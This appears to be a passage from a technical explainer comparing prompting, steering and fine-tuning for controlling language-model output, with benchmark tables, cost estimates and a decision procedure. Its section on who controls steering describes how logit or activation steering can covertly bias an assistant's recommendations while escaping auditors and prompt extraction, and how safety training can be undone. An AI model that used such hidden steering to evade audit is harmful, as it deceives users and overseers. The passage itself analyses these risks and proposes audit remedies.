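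| Undoing it | Delete the prompt | Switch it off | Switch it off | Restore the old weights |
| Harm to other abilities | Usually small | Fluency falls as strength rises | Relevance and fluency fall as strength rises | The model may lose other skills |

PPLM doesn't fit any of these columns. Like a steering vector, it needs the model's weights, but in the DExperts tests it took 270 times as long as plain GPT-2 to generate each token.

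The last two rows depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which an operator can remove later. Reversibility is therefore a reason to choose steering over full fine-tuning, but not over LoRA.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used published results to rate such methods on eight criteria. Prompting did well on computation, data, ease of combination, ease of use and reversibility. The evidence on its reliability was mixed, because small changes in wording or example order can change the result. The paper rated simple steering vectors as good at changing only the intended behavior, but later measurements, described below, make this less certain.

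### The 2021 detoxification test

Liu and colleagues tested whether DExperts could keep GPT-2 from writing toxic text after non-toxic prompts. They drew 10,000 such prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. For each method, they had the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was so slow.

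Perspective API scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A second measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Both describe the worst text a user is likely to see in 25 tries, so they are much higher than the toxicity of a typical continuation. A larger GPT-2 computed the perplexity.

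Liu's team trained the DExperts anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. They set the steering strength to 2. For the fine-tuning option, they trained GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 63 million tokens.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | At least one toxic text | Perplexity | Diversity (Dist-3) |
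|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, smallest experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
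| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, largest experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The fairest comparison of steering with fine-tuning is between DExperts with the largest experts and a model fine-tuned on harmless text, because their perplexities are almost equal. DExperts produced toxic continuations for about a third as many prompts as the fine-tuned model. A likely reason is that DExperts also learned from toxic examples. Using Perspective API to score toxicity doesn't explain the difference, because it was also used to select the fine-tuning text, which should have favored fine-tuning, if anything.

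PPLM had almost no effect, which fits its own paper's unclear results for ordinary prompts.

Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts saw a smaller difference in the same direction. They chose DExperts as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they chose GPT-2, and rated the two equally fluent. DExperts also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3, where it cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

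On sentiment, the choice between steering and fine-tuning was less clear. After further training on positive web text, 77% of the model's continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 94% for DExperts. But the fine-tuned model's perplexity was 30.5, close to GPT-2's and much lower than DExperts'.

These results don't settle the choice for current models, because the test left out the easiest option, which is to ask the model to be polite. GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, so Liu's team had little reason to try that.

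### Asking an instruction-tuned model

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) ran that comparison on three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), using a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each. The prompts were plain requests such as "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", and the researchers did not try to improve the wording. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10. Most tasks used 50 prompts, and the topic task used 20.

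The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral. NeuroLogic is a reweighting method that completes the text greedily after each candidate token and scores the result, much like a single rollout.

| Method | Not toxic | Positive | About world news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several drafts | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
| Prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
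| Prompt with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 |
| Written by a person | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

Prompting outscored the steering methods by only about half a point, which is close to the ratings' typical standard deviation. But the best prompt also beat the steering methods on toxicity and sentiment with Falcon and MPT. The comparison with human writing is weak because the first author wrote all the human texts.

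Instruction tuning didn't make steering work better. FUDGE scored 7.38 for toxicity and 7.63 for sentiment on the base Mistral model, slightly higher than on the tuned version. Tuning did make it possible to put the request in the prompt as an instruction, which worked better than steering.

Prompting did worse on conditions that a program can check by counting. The prompted model kept to a limit of five words 72% of the time, but wrote exactly five words only 12% of the time. It never produced a text with exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic always produced exactly two sentences when that was the condition, compared with 92% of the time for prompting, but it did much worse than prompting on word limits. These were small models from 2023, and newer ones follow such instructions better, as OpenAI's o1 did in the test of self-steering programs described earlier.

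### Benchmarks with steering vectors

Ashok and Póczos tested methods that change token probabilities. The standard comparison for activation steering is *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to answer ordinary questions while bringing in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Each concept had 144 training examples. Half contained the concept, and the fine-tuning methods used only those. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the question, and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

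| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a learned change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
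| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model. On the larger one, prompting improved by half, while the other methods barely changed. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that a model that follows instructions better would gain more from a prompt than from a steering vector.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of features without labeled data. Each feature can serve as a steering vector, and an automated process labels it with a concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these features' low score partly reflects bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to choose and label the features. This greatly improved the score on the same benchmark, bringing it close to LoRA's, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

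The choice also depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided requests into three levels. A broad request might be to express enthusiasm, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Gemma-2 9B on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style.

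| Method | Broad | Specific | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference between average activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS (a learned steering vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages for the vectors than its table does.) On this model, a simple vector did as well as a prompt on broad requests, but no better than no steering on exact ones. A vector shifts the model toward a general tendency, such as enthusiasm, which rarely requires a specific word like "hooray". A user who needs a particular word can ask for it or raise its logit, as in the keyword method described earlier.

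### What each method damages

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models. Besides relevance and fluency, it measures knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. On both models, any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average across these measures.

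The next table shows some of the results for the smaller model. Changes are relative to the unsteered model, on the same 0-to-2 scale as AxBench. The last column shows how much of the overall gain remained when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
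| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR (a learned vector with variable strength) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR, LoRA and full fine-tuning all produced answers that expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompt did, but strayed further from the question. A user who cares much more about the concept than about relevance might still prefer these methods. Yang and colleagues see this as the remaining reason to use activation steering, because its strength can be adjusted to express a concept more strongly than a prompt can.

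The prompts in the first two rows both simply ask for the concept, but the fixed wording reduced relevance almost three times as much. Comparing steering with a careless prompt will therefore make steering look better than it is.

Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage in both benchmarks because it had only 72 examples. It does better when the goal is a skill and there is more data. In the earlier test of mathematical reasoning, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples beat steering with two small models by more than ten points.

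Other 2026 results suggest ways to reduce the damage. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduces A-PSR, a steering method trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a different strength at each token. It compared favorably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests more complicated instructions that a single direction can't represent.

Zhu and Zhu (2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*) steered only the last token of the prompt, or a short run of tokens starting there, and then let the model generate the rest without steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control and preserved more of the model's abilities than steering every token. The balance between control and preserved abilities was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings.

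A brief change to a model's representations can act like a prompt. A prompt influences later tokens through the keys and values it leaves behind. Under certain conditions, changing the representation of one existing token gives exactly the same output from an attention head (one of the units that gather information from earlier tokens) as adding a prompt token would. The proof covers a single head with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model.

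SWAI's large lead over prompting, reported earlier, is consistent with these benchmarks because *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* used Llama models without instruction tuning. Steering is still a sensible choice for such models. The benchmarks cover open models from 2024 with up to 9 billion parameters, so they don't measure the gap on the much stronger models of late 2026.

### The same target, paid for differently

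Fine-tuning and steering can look like rival ideas about how to control a model, but they can share a target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as described earlier, can aim at the exact conditional distribution. If $q$ is the model in training, $p$ the original model, $r(x)$ the reward and $\beta$ the size of the penalty, training maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D(q \,\|\, p)$$

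Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this leads to the target. Define a target distribution $p^*(x) = p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, so maximizing $J$ means bringing $q$ as close as possible to $p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayes' rule by fitting a simpler distribution.

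With $r(x) = \ln p(a \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, the three film reviews from the beginning show how the penalty balances the reward:

| Model after training | Average reward | KL penalty | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| Always writes the "fun" review | −0.05 | 2.30 | −2.35 |
| Exact conditional distribution | −1.10 | 0.51 | −1.61 |

Always writing the most positive review earns the highest reward but the lowest total once the penalty is subtracted. Without the penalty, the model would do best by always writing that review, a failure that Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ also controls the steering strength. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target contains $p(a \mid x)^2$, the stronger version from the earlier example. But training builds this strength into the weights, so changing it requires retraining.

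Korbak, Perez and Buckley separate the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning fits a new model to the target, while methods such as rejection sampling and PPLM are meant to draw samples from it without changing the weights. This distinction helps diagnose failures. If a toxicity classifier misclassifies a dialect as abuse, the target is wrong, and switching from steering to fine-tuning won't help. If the target is right but the text is broken, another method may work.

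The equivalence holds for perfect training, which actual training doesn't achieve. Hubinger and colleagues note that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view doesn't explain some regularities in real training runs, such as the reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

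### When does fine-tuning pay for itself?

Fine-tuning requires most of its computation before the first request, and steering requires some at every token. If fine-tuning takes $F$ seconds to set up and $c_F$ seconds per text, and steering takes $S$ and $c_S$, the total costs are equal after

$$N = \frac{F - S}{c_S - c_F}$$

texts. The DExperts experiment supplies nearly all the numbers, measured on one type of graphics card. Plain GPT-2 and the fine-tuned model both took 0.094 seconds to write 20 tokens.

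We estimate that the further training took about 30 hours, though Liu's team didn't report the time. Their largest non-toxic expert, which was the same size as the fine-tuned model, processed 91.9 million tokens in 14 hours and 35 minutes, or about 1,750 tokens per second. Our estimate assumes that further training ran at the same speed and went through its 63.5 million tokens three times, as the team reported.

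| Alternative to fine-tuning | Set-up | Seconds per 20 tokens | Fine-tuning is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Ignored | 25.39 | 4,300 texts |
| DExperts, largest experts | 16.2 hours | 0.334 | 210,000 texts |
| DExperts, smallest experts | 3.1 hours | 0.186 | 1.1 million texts |
| A method that adds 10% per token | Ignored | 0.103 | 11.6 million texts |

For DExperts with the smallest experts, the break-even point is about 21 million tokens, or 71,000 answers of 300 tokens. A popular service would pass that quickly, while a researcher running one experiment might never reach it.

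Several assumptions in this calculation favor fine-tuning. The timings are for texts generated one at a time, but a busy server generates many at once, which reduces the compute time per text and raises the number of texts needed to break even. Fine-tuning for each new attribute would also take another 30 hours. The calculation treats the results as equally good, although DExperts reduced toxicity much more than further training did.

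A prompt takes almost no set-up, but the model has to read it with every request. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, a 50-token instruction costs as much as writing 10 tokens, or about 3% of the cost of writing a 300-token answer. So when a prompt works, replacing it with fine-tuning saves little unless the instructions are long or the number of requests is enormous.

### Who controls the steering?

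An operator can turn steering down or off without producing a new model. If a toxicity filter starts damaging text about some group, the operator can fix the filter the same day. The unsteered model also remains available for comparison, which makes side effects easier to find. Different users can get different steering strengths from one set of weights.

Steering leaves the unwanted behavior in the model's weights, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without the steering or reverse its direction. Liu's team warn that others could use such methods to generate hateful text. Fine-tuning makes the behavior harder to bring out but doesn't reliably remove it, since even harmless further training can undo safety training.

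Steering is also easy to hide. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, August 2026) argues that someone who sees only a system's output can't tell whether a bias comes from the weights or from steering. The proof is that adding $\ln(q/p)$ to each token's logit turns next-token probabilities $p$ into any other probabilities $q$ over the same tokens. For example, if an assistant recommends each of two products half the time, adding 0.34 to one product's logit and −0.51 to the other's changes the shares to 70% and 30%. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell this assistant from one trained to give those shares.

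Covert training can introduce the same bias, but an operator can switch steering on for a single topic, country or user, and alter it overnight without changing the model's name. An auditor who tests the model, or even inspects its weights, may therefore learn little about the system that people use. Unlike a hidden prompt, a change to the logits or activations leaves no text that a user might get the assistant to reveal.

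Camargo states that the paper is conceptual and doesn't show that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial ends. Some text watermarks already use the same technical ability for another purpose, by shifting token probabilities. Steering may leave traces, such as longer response times or differences from a reference copy of the model.

One proposed remedy is for the provider to run the system on secure hardware that signs a record of the weights, steering rules, sampling settings and time. An auditor could then check that the provider used the rules it declared. The signature wouldn't show that the rules are fair, so someone would still have to examine them. Camargo also proposes that users should be able to tell when payment has influenced a recommendation.

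### A short decision procedure

1. **Try a prompt first** if the model has instruction tuning. Write it for the specific attribute, try several wordings, and compare the results with the model's ordinary output.
2. **Check exact requirements with a program.** For a required word, length or format, generate several drafts and keep one that passes. If almost none pass, block the tokens that break the rule or use sequential Monte Carlo.
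3. **Steer if the model can't follow instructions or the strength must be adjustable.** With access to logits, begin with word scores or small expert models. With access to weights, a learned vector is also worth testing, first on only the opening tokens. Raise the strength in small steps and stop when relevance or fluency starts to fall.
4. **Fine-tune if the model lacks the skill**, or if the expected volume is well past the break-even point and the attribute is unlikely to change. Use removable weights such as LoRA where possible, and keep the original model.
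5. **Use weighted sampling or sequential Monte Carlo if the proportions matter**, for example when estimating what the original model would write under a condition. Prompting, ordinary steering and fine-tuning can all produce good texts in the wrong proportions.
6. **Test the complete system before release**, including abilities that nobody meant to change. Record which steering is active and at what strength, and tell users about any that affects what the system recommends or how it presents disputed subjects.
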